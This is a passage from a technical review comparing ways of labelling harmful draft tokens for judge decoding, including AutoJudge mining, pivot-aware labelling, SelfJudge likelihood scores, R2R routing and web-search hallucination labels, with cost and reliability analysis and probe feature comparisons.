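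If the two models, each writing alone, give different answers to a problem, the search is guaranteed to label at least one token critical. Suppose it labelled none. Then it kept the draft model's token at every mismatch. The two models agree everywhere else, so the final response is exactly what the draft model would have written alone. But the search only keeps a response whose answer matches the reference, so the draft model's own answer must match it too, which contradicts the assumption that the two answers differ. Testing each mismatch separately does not guarantee a critical token, because the replacements are never combined in one response.

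The search may find critical tokens even in a problem that both models solve, because the two models can reach 30 by different routes and a mixture of those routes can still fail.

The proof also assumes that the draft model ranks the same tokens highest when it reads a text as when it writes one, which is only approximately true. Garipov and colleagues found that at 16-bit precision, the usual precision for running these models, hidden states can differ by up to 10% between processing a text in parallel and generating it token by token, because the computer adds numbers in a different order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model ranks higher.

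### Sampled text

With random sampling, an answer can change through luck instead of through the replaced token. Garipov and colleagues handle this with the Gumbel-max trick, which moves all the randomness of sampling into numbers that can be fixed in advance. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. The next token is then

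$$\arg\max_i \left(\log P(i) + g_i\right).$$

This chooses each token with its usual probability $P(i)$. Let $E_i = -\log u_i$, which is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The sum $\log P(i) + g_i$ equals $-\log(E_i / P(i))$, so the chosen token is the one with the smallest $E_i / P(i)$. This ratio is also exponentially distributed, with mean $1/P(i)$, so a token that is twice as probable as another has a ratio with half the mean and is twice as likely to be chosen.

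If the model gives 36 a probability of 0.6 and 38 a probability of 0.4, the logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51 and −0.92. Adding noise of 0.2 for 36 and 0.3 for 38 gives totals of −0.31 and −0.62, and the model writes 36 because its total is higher. If the noise for 38 is 1.1 instead, its total is 0.18 and the model writes 38. The noise is the only random part of the choice, so once it is fixed, the probabilities determine which number the model writes.

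Before each search, the program draws a seed. A pseudo-random generator computes the noise at every position from the seed, the prompt and the text so far. Repeating the search with the same seed gives the same labels, apart from numerical differences.

However, the generator's input includes the preceding text, which means that replacing "so" with "thus" changes the noise at every later position. The target model in effect samples its continuation afresh. Suppose the reference answer is right and the model samples the right answer 90% of the time after either word. Then about one harmless replacement in ten will still change the answer and be labelled "critical", and using a different seed will change which ones are. The trick makes the labels repeatable but no less dependent on luck. Computing the noise from only the seed and the position would keep more of the draws the same, but only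 until a replacement changed the text's length.

### The yield and the bill

On the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, the search found about 130,000 mismatches and labelled about 20% of them critical. This gives about 26,000 critical tokens, compared with an estimated 1,430 negative tokens in TokenCourt. Each problem has roughly 17 mismatches and 3.5 critical tokens. The mined labels are also better placed, because they all fall on mismatches, which is where judge decoding must accept or reject a draft token. Many of the hand labels probably fall on tokens that both models would have written.

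Programming tasks yielded far fewer critical tokens. LiveCodeBench, a set of 880 tasks, has no separate training problems, so Garipov and colleagues split it into five parts and trained on four at a time. Each training set had about 27,000 mismatches, of which 5% were critical, or around 1,350 tokens. That is about two per task, and no more in total than TokenCourt has.

One likely reason is that much of a program consists of names, comments and layout, which can vary freely. Another is that when the target model's program already fails its tests, most replacements will leave it failing, so the search will label them harmless even if they add further bugs. A separate count for the tasks that the target model solves would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't give one.

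The time and money needed depend heavily on the models. Garipov and colleagues report the average time per problem for two pairs of Llama models, and the price of a third run with Llama-3.1-405B through a commercial interface. Sun and colleagues report the GPU time they measured for a 70-billion-parameter target model. The total hours in the first two rows are calculated from the time per problem.

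| Method | Per GSM8K problem | All 7,473 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, 1B draft and 8B target | 65.6 seconds | 136 machine-hours |
| Mining, 8B draft and 70B target | 706.4 seconds | 1,466 machine-hours |
| Mining, 70B target (Sun and colleagues) | not given | about 2,700 GPU-hours |
| Mining, 8B draft and 405B target | not given | about $800, number of problems not given |
| Hand labelling, one response each | 58 to 72 seconds | 120 to 150 person-hours |

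With the smallest pair, the computer takes about as long on one problem as a person takes on one response, but it can run overnight, and a second computer halves the time. The 70-billion-parameter model would take one machine two months. LiveCodeBench took 449 seconds per task with the smallest pair, or about 110 hours in total.

Sun and colleagues call the computation needed for mining "prohibitive". Their figure of 2,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia L40 cards is plausible. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte cards that Garipov and colleagues used, so 1,466 machine-hours would be at least 2,900 GPU-hours. But the job could take far fewer GPU-hours than either figure. For models too large for one card, Garipov and colleagues mostly used a simple set-up that divides the layers among several cards, which then mostly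 run one at a time. The replacements within a problem have to be tested in order, but separate problems can run side by side, which uses the hardware far better.

The run with the 405-billion-parameter model supports this. That model is almost six times as large, but the run cost only about $800, presumably because the provider processes many requests together. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, 2,700 GPU-hours would cost more than three times as much. Labelling one response per problem by hand would cost an estimated $3,000 or more, so mining is probably cheaper for grade-school maths, even with a very large target model.

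Mining labels this way has two drawbacks. The labels are specific to a pair of models, so a team that changes either model should run the search again, while hand labels can be reused. The search also needs much more compute for longer responses. A response ten times as long has about ten times as many mismatches, and each one needs a continuation about ten times as long, so the search takes around a hundred times as much compute. For models that reason over thousands of tokens before answering, "prohibitive" may be a fair description.

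Most public language model APIs exchange text instead of tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. The target model may continue from a slightly different token sequence than the one the search was meant to test.

### Do the labels stay the same?

Sun and colleagues' second objection is that the labels are unstable. They give a figure of 25.4% over four trials but don't state what it is a percentage of. They write that these tokens "maintain consistent criticality", which could mean that 25.4% of all mismatches received the same label all four times, whether critical or harmless. But their chart's caption has the phrase "consistently critical tokens", which suggests that the figure counts only tokens labelled critical all four times.

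If 20% of mismatches are critical in each run, as Garipov and colleagues found on GSM8K, then 25.4% can't be the share of all mismatches that got the same label in all four runs. Even if the labels were assigned at random, a mismatch would get the same label four times with probability $0.8^4 + 0.2^4$, or 41%, and real differences between tokens could only raise this figure. The share could be as low as 25.4% only if far more than 20% of mismatches were critical in these runs. Nor can 25.4% be the share of all mismatches that were critical every time, because that share can't exceed the 20% that are critical in a single run.

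The 25.4% figure appears to be the share of tokens labelled critical *at least once* that were labelled critical all four times. Random labels would give 0.3%, so the mined labels carry a good deal of real information. Suppose that 11% of mismatches always come out critical and that each of the others comes out critical 10% of the time. Each run would then label about 20% of mismatches critical, and 26% of the tokens that were ever critical would be critical every time, which is close to the reported figure. In this example, a little over half of the critical labels from a single run belong to the tokens that are always critical, and the rest are due to chance.

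Even this may be too pessimistic. When a replacement is harmless in one run and critical in the next, the two searches continue from different texts, and a later mismatch in one may not appear in the other. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they matched tokens between runs. If they counted a token missing from one run as harmless in that run, some of the measured instability comes from that choice.

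They also don't say whether they used random sampling. They attribute the variation to the "inherent non-determinism" of generation, which could mean sampling or numerical differences under greedy decoding. Numerical differences do occur. Garipov and colleagues ran greedy speculative decoding on 132 GSM8K problems with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and changed only the number of tokens drafted per cycle, which in theory doesn't affect the output. Accuracy varied between 93.9% and 95.4%, a net difference of two problems. That seems too small to explain such unstable labels, unless small differences early in a search lead to much larger ones later. Sampling is a more likely explanation. If so, the 25.4% doesn't describe the labels in Garipov and colleagues' main experiments, which used greedy decoding.

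The Gumbel-max trick doesn't answer the objection. Four runs with the same seed would agree almost perfectly only because they repeat the same run, and four runs with different seeds would vary as before. Greedy decoding has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. It always produces the same continuation for a given replacement, so the label is repeatable, but a harmless change of wording can still happen to lead that continuation to a wrong answer.

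Sun and colleagues argue that noisy labels make the probe learn "spurious correlations", but they don't test this separately, and there is some reason to doubt it. A logistic regression trained on one random label per token estimates the probability that a token with a given hidden state will be labelled critical. With 130,000 examples, much of the noise averages out. The noise still lowers the probe's measured score, because the probe can't predict random variation in the labels, and it means that more examples are needed. It is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on individual labels or tests a probe on a small set of them.

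### Pivot-Aware Speculative Decoding

The most direct way to reduce the effect of luck is to let the target model finish more than once. Ziashahabi, Bakman and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, Pivot-Aware Speculative Decoding, in *Reject Only Critical Tokens*. They call a critical token a pivot token and define it as one that lowers the target model's chance of success. Success means passing a test suited to the task, such as giving the correct number or a program that works.

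The labelling starts with the draft model proposing a token. If the standard rule of speculative decoding accepts it, the program moves on without labelling it. Otherwise the target model writes $N$ complete continuations from the text before the token, and $N$ more with the draft token added. Let $\hat{U}_{\text{base}}$ be the share of successes without the draft token and $\hat{U}_{\text{cand}}$ the share with it. The token is a pivot if

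$$\hat{U}_{\text{cand}} < 0.8 \, \hat{U}_{\text{base}}.$$

If 90% of the target model's continuations succeed without the draft token, the token is a pivot when fewer than 72% succeed with it. The program keeps the draft token if it is harmless and replaces it with a token from the target model if it is a pivot. As in Algorithm 1, the program therefore tests each token in a text that includes the draft tokens it has already accepted.

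The factor of 0.8 allows for chance, but how well depends on $N$, which Ziashahabi and colleagues don't report. If a harmless token leaves the chance of success at 90%, and the program has estimated the base rate correctly, seven or fewer of ten continuations will succeed about 7% of the time, and the program will wrongly label the token a pivot. With twenty continuations, this happens only about 1% of the time. An error rate of 7% would be a serious problem because only about one token in nine is labelled a pivot.

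Ziashahabi and colleagues mined 32,619 labels from the GSM8K training set, using Qwen3-8B as the target model and Qwen3-0.6B as the draft model. They switched off the models' long reasoning mode to save computation. Of the labels, 3,657 (11%) were pivots. A small neural network trained on these labels reached an AUROC of 0.865 on a held-out fifth of the data. Algorithm 1 produced more labels from the same problems, and with less computation per label, since this method with $N = 10$ needs 20 continuations for each label instead of one. The same computing time could produce 20 noisy labels instead of one fairly reliable one, and the 20 may well be more useful for training a probe. Nobody has yet compared the two methods using equal computing time.

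Unlike Algorithm 1, pivot labelling requires the correct answer to each problem, so it doesn't label a token harmful for turning a wrong answer into a right one. But if the target model never solves a problem, $\hat{U}_{\text{base}}$ is 0. No success rate can be lower, so every draft token in the response is labelled harmless. A probe trained on such examples may learn to ignore errors in hard problems.

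Small losses can also add up, because the program measures each token against the chance of success at that point in the text, which earlier draft tokens may already have reduced. With a tolerance of 20%, five tokens that each cut the chance by 15% would all pass, and together they would bring it from 90% to 40%. Algorithm 1 limits this by comparing every new answer with the original one. Ziashahabi and colleagues prove that rejecting every pivot keeps the success rate at least as high as the target model's, but their proof counts any drop as a pivot, so it doesn't cover labels with a 20% tolerance.

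Their method has a further step that brings the labels closer to what a human annotator would mark. When a token looks harmless, the program uses a Google Gemini model to check the reasoning in the successful continuation of median length. If the check finds a flaw, the program labels the token a pivot. The model's instructions list self-correction as a flaw, so "3 x 12 = 38, wait, that's 36" makes 38 a pivot even though the answer is right.

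This check can only add pivots, so it never makes the system accept a token it would otherwise have rejected, but it can easily add too many. The instructions also count unnecessary steps as flaws, such as a remark about preheating the oven in a sum about flour. The check covers the whole continuation, so a harmless "thus" becomes a pivot if the target model adds an unnecessary step 50 tokens later. Ziashahabi and colleagues don't apply the same check to the continuations without the draft token, which would have shown how often the target model's reasoning is flawed anyway. They also don't report how many of the 3,657 pivots come from this step.

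### Creative writing

Creative writing has no final answer to extract, so Garipov and colleagues adapted their search by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to compare the response before and after each replacement. They used 250 writing tasks that people had submitted to a public chatbot-comparison site and set aside 100 for testing. They labelled a draft token critical if Claude rated the new response worse, and harmless if Claude rated it equal or better. Verdicts from their first judge often varied between runs, so they switched to Claude and took a majority vote of three.

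The search labelled over 70% of the mismatches critical, compared with 20% in grade-school maths and 5% in programming. With so many critical tokens, even a perfect probe could accept only slightly more tokens than the standard rule does. The resulting probe did not improve on ordinary speculative decoding.

Noise alone doesn't quite explain the figure, though Garipov and colleagues attribute it to noisy judgements in a subjective task. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would prefer the old version only half the time. To reach 70%, either single words from the draft model must have made the writing worse, or the judge must have systematically favoured the existing version. The first is hard to believe, because a larger model wrote everything after those words. The judge may, for instance, have preferred whichever response it read first, and Garipov and colleagues don't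 say whether they varied the order.

In maths, the search compares each new answer with the original one. For creative writing, Garipov and colleagues instead compared each new response with the latest version, including all the replacements accepted so far, because this gave more accurate labels. The guarantee about critical tokens then no longer applies, because a judge may find each version as good as the one before it and still find the last one worse than the first.

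The same procedure worked better on short factual answers. With labels mined from 500 questions in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the probe improved on ordinary speculative decoding. These answers are usually a sentence long, so it is easy to check whether two of them name the same person. For tasks where answers are harder to compare, Yoon and colleagues score the change in meaning directly instead of comparing finished answers.

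## Labels from other models and from the model itself

A language model can also read a wrong answer and mark the mistake itself, in place of an annotator. Bachmann and colleagues tried this before they labelled TokenCourt by hand, and gave it up as too imprecise. They report no figures of their own but cite an earlier study that measured how well language models find mistakes.

### Asking a model where the error is

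Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and multi-step arithmetic. They asked five models to find the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The best, GPT-4, was right in only 52.9% of cases. The puzzles needed no expertise, and human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with alphas between 0.979 and 0.998.

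GPT-4 scored 39.8% when asked to read the whole solution and name the wrong step, and 52.9% when asked to judge each step separately. But judging every step gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm, and the models did worse on solutions without a mistake. A small classifier trained on other tasks was better at finding mistakes than a prompted large model, which is an argument for training a probe.

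GPT-4 is now an old model. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports similar failures on school and competition maths, even when the models could see the solution, but the models it tested, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Math, are also old. Newer models do much better. *OPV* reports that most models that reason at length before answering have F1 scores above 90% when judging whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error.

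Identifying the first wrong step is still harder. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports results for four models on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. When the models checked each solution as a whole, they correctly identified that step in 46% to 81% of the faulty solutions. A method that separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began raised the lowest score to 68% and left the highest at 81%. The ProcessBench annotators also often disagreed about these solutions.

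On much harder mathematics, *Hard2Verify* found that GPT-5 could judge individual steps and locate the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close on individual steps but was worse at locating the first error. The strongest models located errors better when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong, much as GPT-4 had in the 2023 study, but weaker models sometimes did worse with this method.

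In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), GPT-5 scores 85.8 at judging steps on the same benchmark, and GPT-5.4 scores 83.9 with a different prompt. These are balanced F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps the model flags and the share of correct steps it doesn't flag. A model can score well on individual steps and still misplace the first error, so *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a similar test for AI agents that use tools, measures the two separately.

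Even a model that scores 86 can produce poor labels when errors are rare, just as a probe with high recall can raise many false alarms. If 50 steps in 1,000 are wrong, about three in four of the steps the model marks as wrong will be correct.

Bachmann and colleagues' task is much easier than this because the questions are simpler, and the labeller already knows which answer is wrong and can compare it with a correct answer to the same question. A current model could probably mark most of those errors well enough to train a probe, so their objection no longer justifies labelling such material by hand. The objection still applies to difficult reasoning, and all these tests concern steps, not tokens. Researchers could check this directly with little effort by having a current model mark the 501 responses that Garipov and colleagues labelled by hand and comparing the two sets of marks.

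### SelfJudge: scoring a replacement by its likelihood

Yoon and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, don't ask the model for a verdict at all. Their method, SelfJudge, works from the probabilities that the target model gives to a fixed text. It compares how likely the draft token $z$ and the target model's own token $y$ are, given the words on both sides:

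$$s = \log P(z \mid \text{before}, \text{after}) - \log P(y \mid \text{before}, \text{after}).$$

A language model that reads from left to right can't compute these probabilities directly. But each of them equals the probability of the whole text, $P(\text{before}, \text{token}, \text{after})$, divided by $P(\text{before}, \text{after})$. The divisor is the same for both tokens, so it cancels when the two probabilities are compared, as does the probability of the words before. This leaves the two terms of the score given earlier. The prefix term compares how likely the two tokens are given the preceding words, and the suffix term measures how much less likely the original continuation becomes after the replacement. The suffix term is a log Bayes factor, the weight of evidence that the later words provide for one token over the other.

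Yoon and colleagues use only the next 20 tokens for the suffix term. Suppose the target model answers "3 x 12 = 36, so 30 are left", and the draft model would have written an asterisk for the multiplication sign. With invented log-probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Text | Log-probability with "x" | Log-probability with "*" |
|---|---|---|
| the sign itself | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| "12" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
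| "=" | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| "36" | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| ", so 30 are left" | −1.5 | −1.6 |

The prefix term is −2.3 − (−0.2) = −2.1. The continuation totals −2.0 after the asterisk and −1.8 after "x", so the suffix term is −2.0 − (−1.8) = −0.2. The two terms add up to a score of −2.3. The wrong product 38 scored −7.6 in the earlier example, so any threshold between those two scores would accept the asterisk and reject 38.

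To choose the threshold, $\tau$, Yoon and colleagues ran the AutoJudge search on 100 GSM8K problems and computed the scores of the tokens it labelled critical. They write that they set $\tau$ at the 0.1 quantile of these scores so that SelfJudge would also reject the tokens that AutoJudge rejects. As written, this rule would instead accept nine tenths of the critical tokens, because SelfJudge labels a token acceptable if it scores above $\tau$.

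SelfJudge probably used the 0.9 quantile or reversed the sign of the scores. It appears to have labelled about 61% of mismatches acceptable and 39% unacceptable, and a threshold that accepted nine in ten critical tokens would be unlikely to have rejected so many. Either way, the method still needs a few problems with checkable answers, and it applies a threshold chosen on grade-school maths to every other kind of text.

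The labels are quick to produce because the target model only reads a short stretch of text for each one, instead of writing a new ending. With an 8-billion-parameter target, Yoon and colleagues produced 69,432 labels in 8 hours from 1,220 prompts covering maths, programming and general instructions. AutoJudge took 82 hours to produce 14,896. With a 70-billion-parameter target on four H100 cards, SelfJudge took 8.5 hours to produce about 53,000 labels. Yoon and colleagues report 120 hours for AutoJudge.

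### What SelfJudge gains

Yoon and colleagues report that SelfJudge accepts 2.06 more tokens per cycle than standard speculative decoding and loses 1.0 point of accuracy, while AutoJudge gains 1.96 tokens and loses 2.7 points. These figures match the averages over five tasks if SelfJudge uses the threshold with the best F1 score and AutoJudge uses a more cautious one, chosen for recall. The comparison is fairer with both thresholds for both methods. In this table, the averages over five tasks, apart from the two pairs just quoted, are calculated from the results for each task:

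| Method and threshold | Four tasks without programming | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AutoJudge, best recall | +0.49 tokens, −1.4 points | +1.96 tokens, −2.7 points |
| SelfJudge, best recall | +0.81 tokens, −0.5 points | +0.69 tokens, −0.2 points |
| AutoJudge, best F1 | +1.70 tokens, −2.3 points | +3.71 tokens, −3.1 points |
| SelfJudge, best F1 | +2.17 tokens, −1.6 points | +2.06 tokens, −1.0 points |

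Most of AutoJudge's average gain comes from programming. With the cautious threshold, it doubled the accepted tokens on LiveCodeBench from 7.9 to 15.8, but the share of problems solved fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, so the extra speed was not useful. On the other four tasks (two maths benchmarks, general knowledge questions and news summaries), SelfJudge was faster and more accurate at either threshold.

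Some of this advantage may come from the number of labels rather than their quality. Yoon and colleagues trained their AutoJudge probe on about a fifth as many labels as they used for SelfJudge, and on far fewer than the 130,000 that Garipov and colleagues mined from GSM8K alone. The comparison is fair for someone with limited computing time, because SelfJudge produces labels much faster, but it doesn't show that a likelihood score defines errors better than a changed answer does.

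SelfJudge lowers accuracy on some tasks. With the F1 threshold, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 45.4% to 42.2%. The larger pair of models did better. With the 70-billion-parameter target, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.0% on GSM8K and fell from 80.6% to 79.8% on the general knowledge questions, while the number of accepted tokens rose on both tasks.

When Yoon and colleagues varied the length of the suffix, accuracy was highest with 20 tokens and lowest with none, so the words after a replacement do help to judge it. Without the standard acceptance rule, the probe accepted only 2.1 tokens per cycle on GSM8K, compared with 9.1 for the standard rule alone and 11.3 for the two together. They explain that they tuned the probe to catch bad tokens and relied on the standard rule to accept good ones that the probe rejected. The probe may also accept few tokens because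 it was trained only on those where the two models disagreed.

### False but fluent replacements

The score is based on the target model's probabilities, so it can miss a false statement that reads well. Suppose a response mentions in passing that a graphite mine opened in 1564, and the draft model would have written 1565. If the target model gives 1564 a probability of 0.30 and 1565 a probability of 0.25, the prefix term is −0.2. Nothing later depends on the year, so the suffix term is about zero. The false date scores −0.2, well above the harmless asterisk's −2.3.

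This does little harm in judge decoding, as with other facts that the target model doesn't know, but it would be a serious fault in a monitor meant to catch invented facts.

The short suffix causes a different kind of miss. If a solution computes a number in its first line and doesn't use it until 30 tokens later, the 20-token suffix looks as natural after a wrong number as after the right one, so only the prefix term can count against the wrong number.

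The replacements that the trained probe accepted most often on programming tasks are mostly harmless, such as an extra line break or "maximum" for "max". But they also include "!=" in place of "==", accepted three times, which is worrying because it turns a test for equality into a test for inequality. The program may still work if the draft model then swaps the two branches that follow, and the share of LiveCodeBench tasks solved rose slightly, from 8.6% to 10.0% with the F1 threshold. However, about nine programs in ten failed with or without the probe, so the damage could easily go unnoticed on this benchmark.

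The score can also be too strict, because it keeps the original continuation fixed. For example, "Let's multiply" and "To find the total, multiply" are equally good openings. But replacing "Let" with "To" while keeping the next token, "'s", makes the text ungrammatical, and the suffix term drops sharply. The same problem affects any rewording that needs different words after it.

### R2R: comparing two continuations

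*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by letting the text after the replacement change. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writes the response, while a small classifier, called the router, decides at each token whether a 32-billion-parameter model should replace that token. The router needs the same kind of label as a judge head, namely whether the small model's token would do harm, although the large model doesn't check whole drafts as it does in speculative decoding.

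The labelling has four steps:

1. The large model writes a full response.
2. The small model reads it in one pass, which shows where it would have chosen a different token. This happened at 10.8% of positions.
3. At each of these positions, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence. The sentence with its own token is already in the original response.
4. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the two sentences. It labels the difference neutral if only the wording has changed, and divergent if the meaning, logic or conclusion has.

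In the pencil problem, the third model would compare "3 x 12 = 36 pencils" with "3 x 12 = 38 pencils" and label 38 divergent, even if the large model would have corrected the product in its next sentence, because the continuation stops before that sentence. A strong model's ability to correct errors therefore has little effect on the labels, and the program can test every replacement separately and in parallel.

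Fu and colleagues labelled 7.6 million tokens this way, and 4.9% were divergent. These were 46% of all mismatches, with 42% in maths and 46% in programming. AutoJudge labelled only 20% of mismatches critical in grade-school maths and 5% in programming. The two studies used different models and problems, and AutoJudge counts a mismatch as critical only if it changes the answer. A mismatch that leads to a different but equally valid approach changes the meaning of the sentence, so Fu and colleagues count it as divergent, but it may still lead to the same answer.

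The work took 448 GPU-hours, including 280 to generate the original responses. Anyone who already has responses from the large model can skip that step. The remaining 168 GPU-hours average about three quarters of a second for each of the 815,000 mismatches.

Before training a router on the labels, Fu and colleagues tested them by generating text with the labelling procedure. They used 17 problems that the large model could solve from AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition. The combined system solved 16 of them, and the small model wrote 97% of the tokens. This is a good test because it shows whether the labels are sufficient when a system follows them perfectly, but 17 problems are very few. Fu and colleagues also prove that the output keeps the large model's quality if every continuation runs to the end of the response and the comparison is reliable. The proof doesn't cover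 continuations that stop at the end of a sentence.

In a second experiment, separating neutral from divergent differences improved accuracy. When Fu and colleagues trained the router to call the large model at every mismatch, the system solved 40% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. With the divergent labels, it solved 55% and used the large model slightly less. Across maths, science questions and programming, the final system averaged 46% accuracy, compared with 50% for the large model alone and 10% for the small one.

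How often a model labels a difference as meaningful seems to depend heavily on the instructions and the material. Yoon and colleagues extended AutoJudge by having a language model judge whether two responses to a general instruction have the same meaning. Judging by their totals, it labelled about 98% of the replacements "same" with a Llama target model, and all but about 10 of 31,000 with a Qwen target. A probe can learn almost nothing about errors from labels this uniform. In Garipov and colleagues' creative writing test, by contrast, Claude rated the original version better for over 70% of the mismatches. Anyone who labels by comparison should have people check a sample of the verdicts first.

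### Checking entities with a web search

All these methods label a draft token by comparing it with the target model's choice. A model's own output has no second version to compare it with, so the labeller has to check whether the text is true. Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to do this.

Obeso and colleagues began with prompts that call for many specific details, such as questions about famous people, court cases and research topics. Five models answered them at length. Claude then picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in each answer, searched for evidence, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. Claude sometimes labelled a phrase that wasn't in the answer, so their program discarded any phrase it couldn't match exactly to the original text.

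In one of several checks on the labels, a person who couldn't see Claude's verdicts looked up 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%. The check also covers only entities that Claude had picked out, so it can't reveal errors that Claude overlooked.

The test with 904 planted errors fills that gap. Claude failed to pick out 175 of the altered details, but it correctly labelled all the others. It also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities as hallucinated, which may do more harm. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, Claude would, at these rates, flag 161 of them and 126 true ones, so 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Some of those labels would be on true but obscure facts for which the search found no evidence, so a probe trained on them may partly learn to detect obscurity.

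The probes scored well despite the noise. The table below gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a version that also trains low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the language model), so it is not strictly a probe.

| Test material | Source of the test labels | Linear probe | With adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Claude with search | 0.87 | 0.90 |
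| Medical answers | Claude with search | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | known answers | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Competition maths | known answers | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In the first two rows, Claude labelled both the training data and the test data, so the scores measure agreement with Claude. A probe that had learned Claude's habits, such as a tendency to flag obscure facts, would score higher for reproducing them. The trivia result is better evidence that the probe detects falsehood, because those labels come from known answers. But the trivia test is easier, since Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right or wrong all five times. In the maths test, the score is the probe's highest value anywhere in the response, so the result shows that the probe can recognise a wrong solution, but not that it can find the wrong token.

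Obeso and colleagues also asked the model that wrote the text whether particular sentences from its own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the model for the task barely helped. The hidden states evidently contain information about errors that the model doesn't use when asked about them.

They describe the search-assisted labelling as expensive but give no price. Other researchers can reuse the labels, which are public and work for more than one model. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers by Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own answers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, reused the labels for Qwen2.5-7B. They report an AUROC of 0.90 for a linear probe on long factual answers, but their AUROC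 and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places in all eight comparisons. One of the two columns is almost certainly wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how well the labels work for another model.

### The label sources compared

Sun and colleagues do without labels altogether, using a rule based on how far the two models' predictions diverge. Anyone who wants to train a probe has to choose among these sources:

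| Source of labels | What it needs | What it costs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mark the error | annotators who can solve the problem | about a minute per response on easy material | annotators disagree about where the error is |
| A language model marks the error | a strong model, preferably with a correct answer for comparison | one or more model calls per response | wrong first step in about 20% to 30% of faulty grade-school solutions; false alarms |
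| Replace a token and compare answers (AutoJudge) | answers that a program can compare | 136 machine-hours for GSM8K with an 8B target, 1,466 with a 70B target | answers change by chance; repaired falsehoods count as harmless |
| Compare success rates over repeated continuations (Ziashahabi and colleagues) | correct answers | many continuations per label | small losses pass and add up |
| Likelihood score (SelfJudge) | the target model's probabilities and a few problems with checkable answers | 8 hours for 69,432 labels with an 8B target | fluent falsehoods pass; some good rewordings fail |
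| Compare the rest of the sentence (Fu and colleagues) | a third model as judge | 448 GPU-hours for 815,000 mismatches | valid changes of approach may count as errors; verdicts depend on the judge's instructions |
| Look up entities on the web (Obeso and colleagues) | a strong model with web search | expensive, no figure given | misses 19% of planted errors; flags 16% of unaltered entities |
| Ask the model about its own text | only the model itself | one short question per sentence | close to guessing on long answers |

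## Extracting the features and training the probe

To train a probe, researchers pair each token's label with a hidden state. In judge decoding they can choose from many states, because two models process every draft token, and each layer of each model computes one state at the token and another at the position before it. The 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models have 16 and 32 layers, so there are 96 candidate states per token.

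### Before or after the token

Suppose the draft model has written "3 x 12 = 38". The target model's state at "=" produced its own prediction for the next token, 36. Its state at "38" exists only once it has read the wrong number. Bachmann and colleagues use the state at the token itself, because that is where the target model seemed to react to mistakes. Garipov and colleagues compared the options on their mined GSM8K labels:

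| State the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before the token ("=") | 0.816 |
| At the draft token ("38") | 0.819 |
| At the target model's own token ("36") | 0.804 |
| At both tokens | 0.826 |

They describe the state at the draft token as substantially better than the state before it, but the AUROCs differ by only 0.003. On a test set of 26,000 mismatches, a fifth of their GSM8K data, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.004. Testing both versions on the same tokens makes the comparison more precise than that, but the difference is still too small to decide which state to use.

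The gap may be small because the probes in this comparison probably read both models' states, as the 0.819 matches the score Garipov and colleagues report for the two models together. If the probes do read both, the states before the token already determine which token each model prefers, so reading the draft token adds little. A probe that read only the target model's state at "=" would have no information about what the draft model wrote, so the position could matter more.

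The probe scores best when it reads both the draft token and the target model's own token. But the target model chooses its token only at the end of the first pass, so reading that token requires a second pass. Speculative decoding is meant to reduce the number of such passes, so Garipov and colleagues used only the draft token.

This choice creates a small complication for the last draft token. The standard rule can check that token using the state before it, while the probe requires the target model to process the token too. An engineer can either add the token to the target model's pass or automatically reject it if it is a mismatch. Garipov and colleagues found the drawbacks of both options negligible.

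### Which model and which layer

Most of the useful information is in the target model's state. In the same tests, a probe scored 0.763 with only the draft model's state, 0.818 with only the target model's, and 0.819 with both. Garipov and colleagues used both in their main experiments because both are available anyway. For their faster implementation in vLLM, they dropped the draft model's state, which simplifies the software with almost no loss in performance. They also used only the target model's state with EAGLE-2, which drafts with a small module attached to the target model instead of a separate draft model.

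This result is awkward for a theory that Sun and colleagues propose about what such probes compute. Let $z_t(i)$ be the score that the target model gives token $i$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and $z_d(i)$ the draft model's score. For any two tokens $i$ and $j$, they define

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big(z_t(i) - z_t(j)\big) - \big(z_d(i) - z_d(j)\big).$$

If the target model scores "36" four points above "38", and the draft model scores it one point below, then $\Delta$ is 4 − (−1) = 5. Sun and colleagues argue that a linear probe on the two models' states draws its boundary in terms of these differences. Calculating them requires the draft model's scores, but removing the draft model's state lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, so a probe can evidently do nearly as well without comparing the two models in this way.

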